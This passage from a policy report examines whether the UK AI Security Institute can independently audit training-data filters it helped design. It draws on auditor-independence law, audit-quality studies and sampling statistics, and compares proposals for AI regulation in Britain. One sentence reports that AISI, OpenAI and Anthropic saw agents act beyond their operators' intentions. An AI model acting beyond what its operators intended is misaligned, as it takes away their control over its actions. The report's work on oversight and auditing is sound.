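- investment services, and legal or expert services unrelated to the audit.

A new oversight board for auditors can add to the list of banned services. Other services, including most tax advice, remain legal if the company's audit committee approves them in advance.

The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, wrote the detailed rules in 2003 and explained the bans by three principles: auditors should not audit their own work, act as the client's managers or argue the client's case. It allowed an exception for system design and several other services if it is reasonable to conclude that the audit will not cover the results. Like the accountants' code, the rules apply to the whole firm.

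Section 201 would clearly bar AISI from auditing a developer's filter if AISI's staff had written the classifier or set its threshold. It would not clearly bar AISI from auditing a developer that had only downloaded the Deep Ignorance code, because publishing research for everyone is not a service to a client. Auditors may also recommend improvements to a company's controls during an audit. By analogy, AISI could tell a developer that its filter lets through lecture notes, but the developer would have to fix the filter itself.

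### Rules for public auditors

Safety institutes are public bodies, so the standards for government auditors fit them better in some ways. *Government Auditing Standards* (US Government Accountability Office, 2018), known as the Yellow Book, covers audits of federal, state and local government bodies and of organisations that receive public money. Auditors who follow it must not design or develop an information system that will play a significant role in managing an area they audit or will audit. An institute that followed this rule would have to decide before starting a research project whether it might later audit the result.

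The standards allow much other advice. They treat it as routine for auditors to share good practices and benchmarking studies they already have. For more substantial work, the auditors must assess the threats to their independence, and the audited body must have someone competent to oversee the work and must accept responsibility for it. This prevents the client from approving whatever the auditors designed without understanding it, which is a common evasion. For a training-data filter, it would mean that the developer's own engineers had chosen the threshold and could explain why.

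The Yellow Book also covers auditors who cannot refuse a task because the law assigns it to them. They may do the work, but they must disclose the threat to their independence in the audit report. This case comes closest to AISI's position, because the British government founded the institute to do both research and evaluation. A disclosure would tell readers which of the institute's staff had worked on a similar filter, so that they could discount the verdict, but it would not make the auditors more objective.

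### Does other work make audits worse?

Studies of American companies became possible in 2001, when the Securities and Exchange Commission began requiring listed companies to disclose what they paid their auditors. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) used the first disclosures, from roughly 3,000 companies, to look for signs that managers had adjusted profits to suit themselves. One sign was unusually large discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that rests on accounting estimates and that a statistical model of normal business does not explain. The other was profits that just met or slightly beat analysts' forecasts. Companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditor showed more of both signs.

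*Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) examined going-concern opinions, the warnings that auditors must add to their reports when they seriously doubt that a company will survive the next year. The auditor rather than the company decides whether to give this warning, and companies hate it, so a compromised auditor should give fewer warnings to clients that pay well. In a sample of more than 1,000 financially distressed companies, the researchers found no link between non-audit fees and the warnings. They suggested that auditors had more to lose from lawsuits and a damaged reputation than they could gain by pleasing a client.

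The two results are compatible, because auditors may hold firm on a public warning that a court could later examine but give way on estimates that few outsiders can check. But the earnings result proved fragile. *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* (Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew, 2003) repeated the analysis with accruals adjusted for each company's performance and found no systematic evidence that auditors had compromised their independence.

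*Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) came closest to testing section 201 itself. It used unpublished fee data from 1995 to 2000 to compare companies that had to correct their accounts with similar companies that did not. If auditors overlook errors in systems that their own firm designed, companies that bought such systems should have had to correct their accounts more often. The study found no significant link between corrections and fees for system design or outsourced internal audit, two of the services that Congress banned. It did find a significant link for a miscellaneous category of other services, while companies that paid their auditor more for tax work had fewer corrections.

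Later reviews generally find little sign that nonaudit services harm audits on average. *Are Auditors Compromised by Nonaudit Services?* (Francis, 2006) found no conclusive evidence linking these services to failed audits. *A Review of Archival Auditing Research* (DeFond and Zhang, 2014) also found little evidence that they damage audits, but better evidence that investors trust the audits less. The law may therefore have protected the appearance of independence more than the quality of audits. That protection still has some value, because an audit is nearly useless if nobody believes it.

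These studies share a weakness. Companies chose how much consulting to buy, so one with complicated finances might buy a lot and also report odd-looking profits, whatever its auditor did. Averages over thousands of companies can also hide a few disasters like Enron.

A finding about future business is more worrying for AISI, because AISI hopes to get access to the next models of the companies it assesses. Causholli, Chambers and Payne (2014), in *Future Nonaudit Service Fees and Audit Quality*, studied clients that later bought more services from their auditor. Before Sarbanes-Oxley, these clients' reported profits showed more signs of manipulation in the period before the extra purchases, which suggests that auditors had been lenient in the hope of winning the work. The pattern disappeared after the Act.

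The best experimental evidence comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In the trial group they reported far more accurately, and the plants then cut their pollution. The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most, but it does show that dependence on the audited company can corrupt an audit even when the auditor didn't help design what it audits.

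### Where the comparison with AISI holds

AISI charges developers nothing for testing and publishes much of its research. Both facts weaken the comparison with Andersen, which advised Enron in private, so no outsider could test the advice before Enron failed. But an audit of a developer's filter would be just as private.

AISI depends on access to unreleased models as auditors depend on fees, but access is harder to replace. An accounting firm that loses a client can look for another, while only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and AISI needs most of them to cooperate. AISI also does not face the pressures that may have kept auditors honest in the going-concern study. Andersen effectively went out of business in 2002 after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice over Enron documents, and the Supreme Court's reversal in 2005 came too late to save it. If AISI approved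 a filter that missed material it should have removed, it would be embarrassed and might face a critical parliamentary report, but investors could hardly sue it and no rival institute would take its place.

Section 201 also depended on companies having more than one firm to choose from. A listed company that wanted a new accounting system could hire one large firm to build it and another to audit the accounts. A developer that had AISI's help with a filter would have trouble finding another body with the clearances and experience to audit it, so a strict ban on the dual role might leave the filter unaudited.

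The terms of the EPRI memorandum would be much easier to adopt, because they keep the parties' conclusions separate without splitting an institution or requiring legislation. AISI could keep running experiments with developers while still refusing to write joint conclusions about whether a filter is good enough. But the NRC can rely on a non-binding memorandum because it also has legal powers. A developer that disliked AISI's independent conclusion could still refuse to show AISI its next filter.

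## A worked audit of a filter the institute helped to design

In this hypothetical case, a developer is about to release an open-weight model. It has screened 400 million documents with the publicly downloadable two-stage filter from the Deep Ignorance study, without help from AISI or EleutherAI. It now asks AISI to confirm that the filter worked, and offers access to its filtered corpus, the discarded documents and its training records.

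Suppose the filter removes the same share of documents as it did from the study's later-stage data, which O'Brien and colleagues screened with both the keyword list and the classifier. The keyword list flags 37.4 million documents, or 9.36% of the corpus. The classifier marks 19.8 million of those for deletion and lets the other 17.6 million through, which is 4.4% of the corpus. The remaining 363 million documents contain too few keywords to reach the classifier.

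The developer therefore trains on about 380 million documents. The estimates below for the whole retained corpus use the rounder figure of 400 million, which makes them about 5% too high.

### Defining the target

Before AISI can count the documents the filter missed, it has to decide which ones the filter should have caught. The easy choice is the study's own definition, including the unpublished criteria, which AISI's researchers presumably still have.

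That definition was made for an experiment. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a real deployment needs careful boundaries between acceptable and unacceptable content, but say they did not take on that problem and simply used WMDP as their target. If AISI reused the definition, it would be judging a commercial model against a boundary chosen for convenience.

AISI must also decide whether to count documents or passages. Rathi and Radford concluded from their experiments that models can learn effectively from short stretches of text inside longer documents. If a forty-page review article contains two relevant paragraphs, an auditor who judges the article by its main topic will call it harmless, although the model will still be trained on those paragraphs. Counting passages would be more accurate, but auditors would take longer to read each document.

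AISI's past work helps at this step because its staff have already argued over borderline cases, and a newcomer would need months to find the difficult ones. But it is also a problem because they have published a paper that depends on one way of settling those cases. Settling them the same way again would look like ordinary scientific consistency, so AISI could keep the old boundary without anyone there feeling biased.

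The definition determines the audit's result if the developer has claimed that its training data contains no useful material on biological weapons. If the developer has claimed only that it ran the published filter, AISI is checking a procedure, and the definition hardly matters.

### The filter's error rate

AISI can check the procedure by rerunning the filter on the developer's machines and comparing the deletions with the developer's log. A mismatch would reveal a changed threshold or an undisclosed exemption. The study's team screened a collection of similar size in about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors. AISI's experience helps a little, although the code is public and any competent engineer could run the same check.

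A successful rerun shows that the developer used the filter, but not how many hazardous documents the filter misses. In the published study, the keyword list caught 98% of the target documents in the labelled test set, but that figure is much less informative about the filter's misses than it looks.

The test set held 10,809 target documents. Of these, 9,782 were WMDP papers or rewritten versions of them, and the other 1,027 were web pages, the kind of document that makes up most of a developer's corpus. But the team had labelled only web pages that the keyword list had already flagged, so the list could not miss any of them. The published catch rate was 98.02% without the web pages and 98.21% with them, exactly as expected if the list caught all 1,027. The test therefore measures how the list performs on scientific papers and rewritten papers, but not how many hazardous web pages it overlooks.

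This is an instance of a general problem. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) studies searches that pick out relevant items from a large collection, as lawyers do when they must disclose documents to the other side. It proves that labels on the selected items cannot put any useful limit on the number of relevant items the search missed. Two collections could have identical selected items, yet every unselected item could be relevant in one and none in the other. Someone who read only the selected items could not tell the collections apart. The only way to learn about misses is to read some of the unselected items.

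The errors of the two stages also compound. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, a polemic about the software that lawyers use for such searches, point out that the catch rate of a sequence of methods is the product of their separate catch rates. In their example, three stages that catch 70%, 80% and 75% of the relevant documents together catch only 42%. If the keyword list really caught 98% and the classifier recognised 90% of what the list passed to it, the developer's filter would catch about 88%.

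The developer's corpus may also differ from the study's. The team trained its classifier only on English text, and the study's web pages were in English too. A developer that trains on thirty languages can't rely on error rates measured only in English.

AISI's past work on the filter is a slight disadvantage at this step. Anyone who reads the paper's appendix closely can see where the web pages came from, but people tend to be less suspicious of their own institute's methods than of other people's. AISI's name is also on the paper that reports the 98%, so AISI would have to explain a low estimate of the catch rate in public.

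### Counting what remained

To estimate the residue, the auditors read a random sample of retained documents. Suppose they read 30,000 and find none on target. The corpus may still contain some. If a fraction *p* of the corpus is on target, the chance that *n* random documents include none on target is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditors find the *p* at which that chance falls to 5% and report it as an upper limit with 95% confidence. For large samples this limit is close to 3/*n*, an approximation known as the rule of three.

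Here the limit is 3/30,000, or one document in 10,000. Even if the sample were completely clean, 400 million documents could still include up to 40,000 hazardous ones. The study's team used a dataset of 24,453 documents to attack its own filtered models.

The comparison overstates the danger of the residue. Experts selected the papers in the attack dataset, and the team trained on them in a concentrated burst, whereas 40,000 leftover web pages would vary in quality and be thinly spread among harmless text. Nobody knows how many scattered documents it takes to teach a model something dangerous. Glarou and Jaggi, who tested filtering on medical text, note that missed documents remain available for ordinary training, and say their experiments do not resolve the effect of missed subjects. AISI can therefore put a limit on the residue but cannot say which limit is safe.

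The auditors can lower the limit by reading more documents, but the work grows quickly.

| Largest residue the auditors could rule out | Documents to read, all clean | Reading time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 hours |
| 24,453 | 49,000 | 1,600 hours |
| 2,445 | 490,000 | 16,300 hours, or about nine working years |

A cleverer sampling plan would not help much. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that any method that is valid whatever the collection contains must read, on average, at least about a third as many documents as simple random sampling, even if it chooses each document based on earlier ones. An auditor could run a new classifier over the corpus and read only the most suspicious documents. This is a good way to find residue, and one bad find may be enough to disprove a developer's claim. But if the search finds nothing, that result is only as reliable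 as the new classifier.

Sampling only the 17.6 million documents that the keyword list flagged and the classifier then let through is a fair test of the classifier, and the auditors should report it as that. These documents at least mention the subject, so they seem the most likely place for mistakes. If the auditors read 30,000 of them and find none that should have been removed, the upper limit on missed documents in that group is 17.6 million × 3/30,000, or about 1,760. A developer would be happy to publish that number, but it doesn't cover the 363 million documents that the list never flagged, where a relevant page in unusual vocabulary would be.

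The developer may prefer a percentage, such as "we removed 98% of hazardous documents". To check it, the auditors must also sample the discarded documents, because the percentage depends on how many hazardous documents the filter caught as well as how many it missed. If 10% of the 19.8 million discarded documents are on target, the filter caught about 2 million, and a residue of at most 40,000 means it caught at least 98%. If only 1% are on target, the same residue means it may have caught only 83%. A careful report would give both the residue count and the percentage.

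AISI's past work doesn't affect this arithmetic, which would be the same for an accountant or a rival institute. But the arithmetic assumes that the people reading the documents recognise every hazardous one, and AISI's past work strongly affects whether they do.

### Whether the filtered data trained the model

The auditors must next link the filtered corpus to the released model. The fingerprints and logs described at the start are probably enough to catch honest mistakes, since a careless engineer who adds an unscreened archive of papers to a later training run will usually leave a record of it. O'Brien and colleagues drew almost a quarter of the tokens in their later stage from academic papers, which also accounted for most of the documents the filters removed at that stage. The auditors should therefore check the later stages separately, because problems there could be hidden in totals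 that include a large number of clean web pages.

Catching a developer that lies is harder. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose that the developer give the auditor a transcript of the training run, containing the data in order, the code, and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), and that the auditor then make several checks.

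1. The developer has to derive the model's random starting point and the order of the data from a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole dataset. If it alters a single document afterwards, the required order changes completely, so a false dataset will not match the checkpoints.
2. A model briefly remembers the documents it has just read better than others. The auditor tests whether each checkpoint shows this effect for the data that the developer says came just before it.
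3. The auditor repeats the training between a few pairs of checkpoints and compares the results.

The new tests add about 1.3% to the computation needed for training if the auditor samples 1% of the data, not counting the computation used to repeat segments. The researchers tried them on small models, mainly one with 124 million parameters. In one experiment they divided the run into 18 segments and secretly added text from a different source to one of them, equal to 5% of that segment's data. The memory test did not detect the extra text, but repeating the segment did.

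That addition came to about 0.28% of the whole run. The WMDP attack papers make up a share ten times smaller, at roughly 150 million of the 550 billion tokens each Deep Ignorance model was trained on, or 0.03%. Choi and colleagues accept that their method would miss a modest amount of data added in a few segments. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because nobody knows that data in advance. The test would catch a developer that had skipped the filter, but perhaps not one that had put back a small, well-chosen collection.

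The developer in this example also came to AISI after training. If it did not derive the data order from a fingerprint before training began, the strongest check is no longer possible, and AISI would have to rely on logs, checkpoints and a few repeated segments of training.

AISI's past work on filtering neither compromises it here nor gives it much of an advantage. The study did not include a method for proving which data trained a model, so AISI has no such method of its own to defend. Its staff have trained experimental models, which should help them read the records.

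### The model's behaviour

Finally, AISI tests the finished model. Its past work is most useful at this step, because its staff ran the study's attacks and know which ones work. They could rerun the longest one in about 17 hours on two processors.

The results would be harder to interpret than they were in the study, because a commercial developer has no reason to train an unfiltered version of its model for comparison. Suppose the new model scores 45% on the team's version of the WMDP test, which leaves out guessable questions. That could mean that the filter is good or that the model is weak. Six open models of similar or smaller size scored between 52% and 65%, but the study's own unfiltered model scored 43% because the team had trained it on relatively little text.

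AISI could ask the developer to train two small models, one on the corpus before filtering and one on the corpus after. Comparing them would measure the filter's effect on this corpus, though not in the model the developer is about to release. Each of the study's models took about 15,600 processor-hours to train, which a large company could easily afford.

AISI's past work also has some drawbacks for the audit. The WMDP test, which its staff know best, has the same gaps as the filter. An auditor should also use the October 2026 attack that rewrites a model's parameters, but AISI would then be judging the developer by a test that reflected badly on its own study.

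### A blind spot that honest reviewers share

The sampling arithmetic assumed that reviewers classify every item correctly. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari state this as a condition of their proofs, and relax it only when auditors know the minimum share of relevant items their reviewers would catch. The assumption of perfect review is weakest when the auditor helped to design the filter.

Suppose that one in 2,000 of the 400 million retained documents is on target, or 200,000 in all. A random sample of 30,000 should contain about 15 of them. AISI's reviewers judge the sample by the same definition that shaped the filter, and many of the on-target documents got through because that definition describes them badly. If the reviewers recognise a fifth of the on-target documents, they find 3 of the 15 and estimate the residue at 3/30,000 of 400 million, or 40,000 documents, when the true figure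 is 200,000.

Even after the usual allowance for chance, the estimate is too low. With three finds, the 95% upper limit is about 103,000 documents, roughly half the real number. In about one audit in twenty, the same reviewers would find nothing and report that at most 40,000 documents remained.

Reading ten times as many documents would make the reviewers more confident in the wrong estimate. A sample of 300,000 would contain about 150 target documents, and the reviewers would recognise 30 of them. Their estimate would still be 40,000, but its upper limit would fall to about 54,000.

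This can happen without anyone at AISI being lenient. A more conscientious reviewer would apply the definition more faithfully and still miss the same twelve documents. The accountants' safeguards protect people's judgement, so they would not reduce this error, which is in the written definition.

A private auditor with no connection to AISI could make the same mistake. It would find the same 3 documents if it used the same definition, and it might well do so, because the WMDP materials are the best-known public ones. AISI is more likely to make the mistake because it helped to design the filter, so it already has the definition, staff who are used to it and a peer-reviewed paper to justify it.

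The figure of one fifth is an assumption, and the problem shrinks if reviewers do better than that. Reviewers who recognised 80% of the target documents would find 12 and estimate 160,000, which is close enough to be useful. Nobody has measured the real figure for documents that passed through this filter. In the legal searches that Grossman and Cormack describe, an expert who judges a whole collection does well to find about 65% of the documents that a second expert independently judges relevant. Legal relevance is not the same as hazardous biology, but this result shows that even capable readers with no stake in the outcome often disagree.

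### Trying the remedies

The table shows six remedies applied to the sample with 15 target documents. The calculations are based on the assumption that anyone who uses AISI's definition recognises 20% of the target documents, and that independent experts with their own definition recognise 65%, as in the legal searches.

| Remedy | Threat it mainly meets | Target documents found, of 15 | Main cost |
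|---|---|---|---|
| A separate team inside AISI | Familiarity, if the team has not worked with the developer | 3 | Takes scarce specialists from other work |
| Recusal of the study's authors | Self-review, so far as it comes from pride | 3 | Loses the people who know best where filters fail |
| Criteria fixed in advance | Self-interest and intimidation | 3 | A fresh sample after every change to the filter |
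| Outside experts who write their own definition | Self-review, including the shared blind spot | About 10 | About 1,000 more hours from readers with security clearance |
| A second institute repeating the work | Self-interest, and self-review if it starts from its own definition | 3 or about 10 | A second government sees the corpus |
| Publishing disagreements | Advocacy and intimidation | No change | A developer may refuse the next audit |

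An institute would probably try separate teams and recusal first, because it can arrange them by itself. They reduce the chance that someone defends old work out of pride or does a favour for a former colleague. Neither changes the count in the example, since the new team would use the same manual. The researchers who ran the study are also the people most likely to know that the published 98% is weak evidence about web pages. AISI could keep them as witnesses who answer the auditors' written questions but do not read the sample or see a draft. The US nuclear regulator does something similar when it shares data with the industry's research institute and reaches its conclusions separately.

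*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for a profession of independent AI auditors, recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and the companies they audit, and limits on the other services auditors may sell. These measures would address financial conflicts and divided loyalties better than internal recusal, and outsiders could check that AISI was following them. They would not help reviewers who had no conflict of interest but were using a faulty definition.

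Suppose AISI had decided to report a failure if the estimated residue was more than 30,000 documents. With three finds, the estimate is 40,000 and the filter fails. The developer then argues that one of the three documents is borderline. This may sound reasonable, and an institute that wants to see the developer's next model has a motive to agree. But if AISI does, the estimate falls to about 27,000 and the filter passes. AISI can refuse without seeming hostile if it has settled the definition, the sample size, the pass mark and the treatment of borderline cases before anyone reads a document.

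Fixing the criteria also protects the statistical guarantees that Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari derive, which hold only if the auditors' labels played no part in designing the filter. If AISI reports its three finds and the developer adjusts the filter to catch them, the old sample can't show that the new filter works. AISI has to draw a new sample and spend another 1,000 hours reading it. For the same reason, AISI couldn't reuse the documents that the Deep Ignorance team labelled to build and tune the filter.

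Only a different definition of hazardous content directly addresses the blind spot. AISI would ask biosecurity experts who had no part in the study to write down what they consider hazardous, without seeing WMDP or the study's criteria, and then to read the same 30,000 documents. They should not know which documents the keyword list flagged or how AISI's reviewers marked them. Grossman and Cormack warn that when reviewers know or can guess the earlier decisions, the resulting estimate may be wrong by any amount.

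With the assumed catch rates, the outside experts would find about 10 of the 15 documents and AISI's reviewers 3, with about 2 in common. Biologists estimate animal populations by multiplying the sizes of two catches and dividing by the number of animals caught twice. The same method here gives 3 × 10 ÷ 2, or 15, which is the true number. The method is rough with counts this small, since an overlap of 1 would have given 30. It also fails if the two teams make the same mistakes. If the outside experts had used AISI's definition, they would have found the same 3 documents, and the formula would have given 3.

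Some of the extra documents that the outside readers mark may be harmless. If each reader wrongly marks one harmless document in 1,000, the sample will produce 30 false alarms, twice the number of genuine target documents. People from both teams would have to reread and discuss every document that either team had marked. This would be quick, since there would be perhaps fifty of them, and AISI would learn from the disagreements where its definition is too narrow.

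If AISI can't manage a complete second reading, it can test its reviewers instead. The outside experts choose 100 documents they consider hazardous, and someone mixes these into the sample without telling the reviewers. If the reviewers spot only 20, AISI should multiply its estimate by about five. This takes the outside experts days rather than months and supplies the detection rate the statistical method needs. The planted documents must resemble those the filter tends to miss, though. If the experts took them from the WMDP papers, the reviewers would recognise nearly all of them and AISI would be falsely reassured.

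Finding the experts would be a problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that many specialists in advanced AI own shares in the leading companies. The readers here need to know biology more than AI, which widens the choice, but they also need security clearance. AISI would presumably pick them itself, and it could pick people who think as it does. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would assign auditors to audits, and the same idea would work for an institute that needs reviewers of its own methods.

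An institute in another country could repeat the whole audit with its own sample. If it used its own definition, it would give the same protection as the outside experts without depending on AISI's choice of people or on AISI's relationship with the developer. If it used the published materials, it would find about 3 documents and agree with AISI on 40,000, and readers would reasonably but wrongly take the agreement as confirmation.

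**Publishing disagreements.** Suppose the outside experts' estimate is about 130,000 documents and AISI's is 40,000. AISI could publish only its own figure, an average, or both figures with a short explanation of why they differ. Publishing both would show readers how much the answer depends on the definition. It would also make it harder for AISI to defend its old boundary quietly or for a developer to press for the lower number. AISI could do this without revealing hazardous text by giving only the counts and a general description of the disputed subjects, but it would have to check that the description did not point people towards the gap in the filter.

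The developer would dislike the result, because it followed a published method in good faith and the headlines would use the higher figure. It could refuse to let AISI publish, since none of AISI's public agreements settles who controls the results. AISI should therefore get the developer's written consent to publish both estimates before drawing the sample, while the developer doesn't yet know whether the counts will give it a reason to refuse.

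## Proposals to separate research from enforcement in Britain

AISI has no legal power over developers, so a developer can refuse an audit or refuse to let AISI publish one. Several proposals would change how Britain checks developers' safety claims. They differ on whether AISI or someone else should judge those claims, and therefore on whether the people who helped develop a filter would also judge a company's use of it.

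### The committee's report

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued for new law in its report of 18 November 2026. It credited AISI's success to companies' voluntary cooperation and the institute's access to talent, and said both must be protected and strengthened. But it warned that AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models.

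None of the committee's ten gaps is about training data as such, but five of them bear on filtering:

- Independent verification of safety claims. A developer's statement that it filtered its data is a safety claim, so this gap covers it.
- Statutory powers for access to models. If Parliament drafted the power in those words, a developer could argue that it does not extend to the training corpus.
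- Controls on training, which the committee groups with internal use of models and with containment. Rules on training could require developers to keep filter logs and fingerprints from the start, which an auditor cannot reconstruct afterwards.
- Safeguards for irreversible release. The committee notes that Chinese developers in particular are producing open-weight models, which are hard to control once they are out.
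- Definitions of acceptable harm. An auditor can estimate how many hazardous documents a filter missed, but nobody has said how many are tolerable.

The committee wants the government to decide which risks society should accept, informed by research and accountable to Parliament. In a filter audit, AISI would then estimate how much unwanted data the filter had missed, and someone else would decide how much was acceptable. At present AISI would have to do both, and a developer could pressure it on both. The committee's summary does not name a body to hold the new powers, though its description of AISI suggests it would be a different one.

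The committee also favours a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, alongside targeted legislation, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. Under such a duty, a developer facing a claim over a released model could use a favourable filter audit as evidence that it had taken care. More developers might then volunteer for audits, but they would also have more reason to look for a lenient auditor.

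The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had questioned AISI, the developers and officials on 13 October. The witness list in its *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) shows how few people work in this field. Owen Larter, who appeared for Google DeepMind, co-wrote the company's announcement of its research partnership with AISI. Liam Booth-Smith, the former Downing Street chief of staff, appeared for Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who had advised on the Deep Ignorance study at AISI, appeared as co-founder and chief scientist of an organisation called Resolution.

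Members of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked the companies how they work with AISI, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The chair, Liam Byrne, afterwards complained of "disarray among the tech giants" over which rules were needed. His public comments on the session did not mention training data or AISI's independence.

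### Five designs

In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, called for a dedicated regulator, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI, would make AISI itself the regulator. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues instead that AISI should be independent but have no regulatory powers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would have AISI help write requirements for private assessors. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists has proposed its clearinghouse, which would accredit and fund assessors.

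All five proposals concern AI safety in general, so the table applies them to a training-data filter.

| Design | Who would judge a developer's filter | What AISI would do |
|---|---|---|
| AISI as regulator (ControlAI) | AISI | Research, testing and enforcement |
| Dedicated regulator (Ada Lovelace Institute) | The regulator | Probably give it technical advice |
| Independent AISI without powers (Tony Blair Institute) | Outside assessors, with AISI's support | Research, and promotion of common methods |
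| Certified private firms (Cavanaugh and Camilleri) | The firms | Help to set the requirements they must meet |
| Clearinghouse (Federation of American Scientists) | Assessors the clearinghouse accredits and funds | Nothing in the American proposal |

### AISI as the regulator

ControlAI wants AISI to have authority to regulate, oversee and enforce safety standards for the most advanced models. This would greatly reduce the self-interest threat. If AISI could order a developer to open its corpus, it could write a harsh report without risking access to the developer's next model. Its inspectors could also draw on its researchers, much as America's nuclear regulator kept its own research staff after the 1974 split.

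The self-review threat would remain, and its consequences would be more serious. If AISI turned its published preference for over-removal into a binding standard, a developer that removed only 1% of its documents would face a penalty instead of written criticism. If the developer appealed on the grounds that the threshold was arbitrary, AISI would have to defend a threshold that its own researchers had helped to justify.

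Developers would also become more careful about joint research if AISI could fine them. An engineer who now tells AISI about a weakness in a safeguard expects help fixing it. If that disclosure could lead to a fine, the company's lawyers would probably want to attend meetings with AISI.

ControlAI's draft *UK ASI Security Bill* defines danger by what a model can do. Its definitions include the ability to independently gain unauthorised access to information systems, or to independently design or obtain high-risk technologies. An inspector applying these definitions would mostly test the finished model, so evidence about a training-data filter would matter only indirectly. A model that only explained a dangerous technique to a person might not meet the definitions.

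If AISI enforced rules on containing AI agents, it would also have to police itself. Narayan (2026) told Parliament on 7 September, in *Artificial intelligence update*, that AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the organisations that had reported agents acting beyond their operators' intentions. Somebody else would therefore need to check AISI's own test systems.

ControlAI presents its plan as something the government has already partly promised, because ministers said they would make AISI a statutory body. But AISI could become a statutory body without gaining regulatory powers. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* describes the aim of that promise as strengthening AISI's voluntary collaboration with developers. An Act with that aim would make AISI harder to abolish but give it no new right to see a training corpus.

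Parliament has worried about AISI's closeness to industry since at least 2024, when a House of Lords committee warned of regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the companies it is meant to oversee. Burges Salmon's *Large language models and generative AI House of Lords report* lists stronger governance and transparency at the institute among the committee's recommended defences. AISI was not a regulator then either, so the committee evidently thought that a body without regulatory powers could be captured.

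### A separate regulator that takes AISI's advice

The Ada Lovelace Institute has proposed a regulator that could compel developers to provide models for testing, set conditions for release and intervene when it found harm. The group credits AISI with world-class technical capacity but describes it as disconnected from regulatory action. The new regulator could act on AISI's findings, so AISI could report a bad training-data filter without also having to decide whether to stop the release.

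This separation would protect the enforcement decision much better than the measurement. Suppose the new regulator orders the developer in the worked audit to open its corpus. It has powers but few biologists, so it asks AISI what counts as hazardous, which classifier to run and how to interpret the results. The regulator's reviewers use AISI's definition, so they miss the same documents AISI's reviewers would, and the regulator approves the filter in good faith. Readers see two public bodies agree and reasonably trust the result more, although both relied on AISI's judgment.

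Recruiting specialists from AISI would not solve this, since they would bring their views of the method with them. The regulator would need the right and the money to ask biosecurity experts outside AISI for their own definition. It could also publish AISI's advice and name any advisers who had worked on filtering, so that developers and outside scientists could see which parts of the verdict rested on AISI's earlier work.

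Parliament would also have to decide what AISI may tell the regulator. If AISI could pass on everything it learned in joint research, companies would share less with it. If the law kept research confidential, AISI might find that a filter had missed a whole category of documents but be unable to warn the regulator. Companies would presumably ask for confidentiality, and ministers might agree because AISI's research depends on the companies' cooperation.

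### An independent institute without powers

The Tony Blair Institute wants AISI to be an arm's-length body, a public body that ministers fund but do not run day to day. AISI would advance the science of evaluating advanced models, promote international standards for safety tools, and support outside assessments of models and of developers' safety practices. Training-data filtering is a safety practice, so supporting outside assessments of it would be close to auditing it.

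Greater distance from ministers would help AISI resist pressure from its own government. At the October hearing its director, Henry de Zoete, shared a panel with the most senior civil servant at the Cabinet Office, which houses the institute. Outsiders would find it easier to believe findings, whether adverse or favourable, from a body that did not answer to that department.

But AISI's dual role would remain, and might grow, as it would develop methods, urge other countries to adopt them and help assessors apply them. If it promoted the Deep Ignorance filter as a standard, it would have a larger stake in the filter's success than it has now. Access would still depend on companies' goodwill unless Parliament gave another body the power to demand it. The Tony Blair Institute opposes making AISI a regulator, and a good argument for this position is that companies may tell a research body things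 they would keep from an inspector.

### Certified firms and a clearinghouse

Cavanaugh and Camilleri start from the 17-day interruption of access in autumn 2026 and look for work AISI could do that relies less on unreleased models. They suggest that AISI help set requirements for firms that assess AI in sensitive settings, such as critical national infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service (UKAS), the national body that checks the competence of testers and certifiers, could then certify firms that meet them. Ministers would have to widen AISI's remit first.

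If this design were used for filters, AISI's staff would not take part in individual audits. They would not negotiate with the developer or read its documents, so the familiarity and self-interest threats to AISI would shrink. But the firms would face their own self-interest threat, because Cavanaugh and Camilleri expect certification to help firms win private contracts, and a firm that wants more of those has a reason to please its clients.

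AISI's judgement would still affect audits through the requirements. If the requirements included the WMDP definition of hazardous biology, every certified firm would share its blind spot, and a developer could not avoid it by changing auditors. UKAS would check whether firms could follow the requirements but would not assess the requirements themselves. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also hope that AISI's Inspect software will become the industry standard and that British firms will work with the team refining it. This would save new firms money but make their results less independent of AISI's.

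The Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse would address the firms' self-interest more directly by funding the assessors itself. The pollution trial in Gujarat, which also paid auditors centrally, suggests this can work. A British clearinghouse could also refuse to assign anyone who had worked on the filter, whether at AISI or EleutherAI, and could have two teams assess the same corpus using separate definitions.

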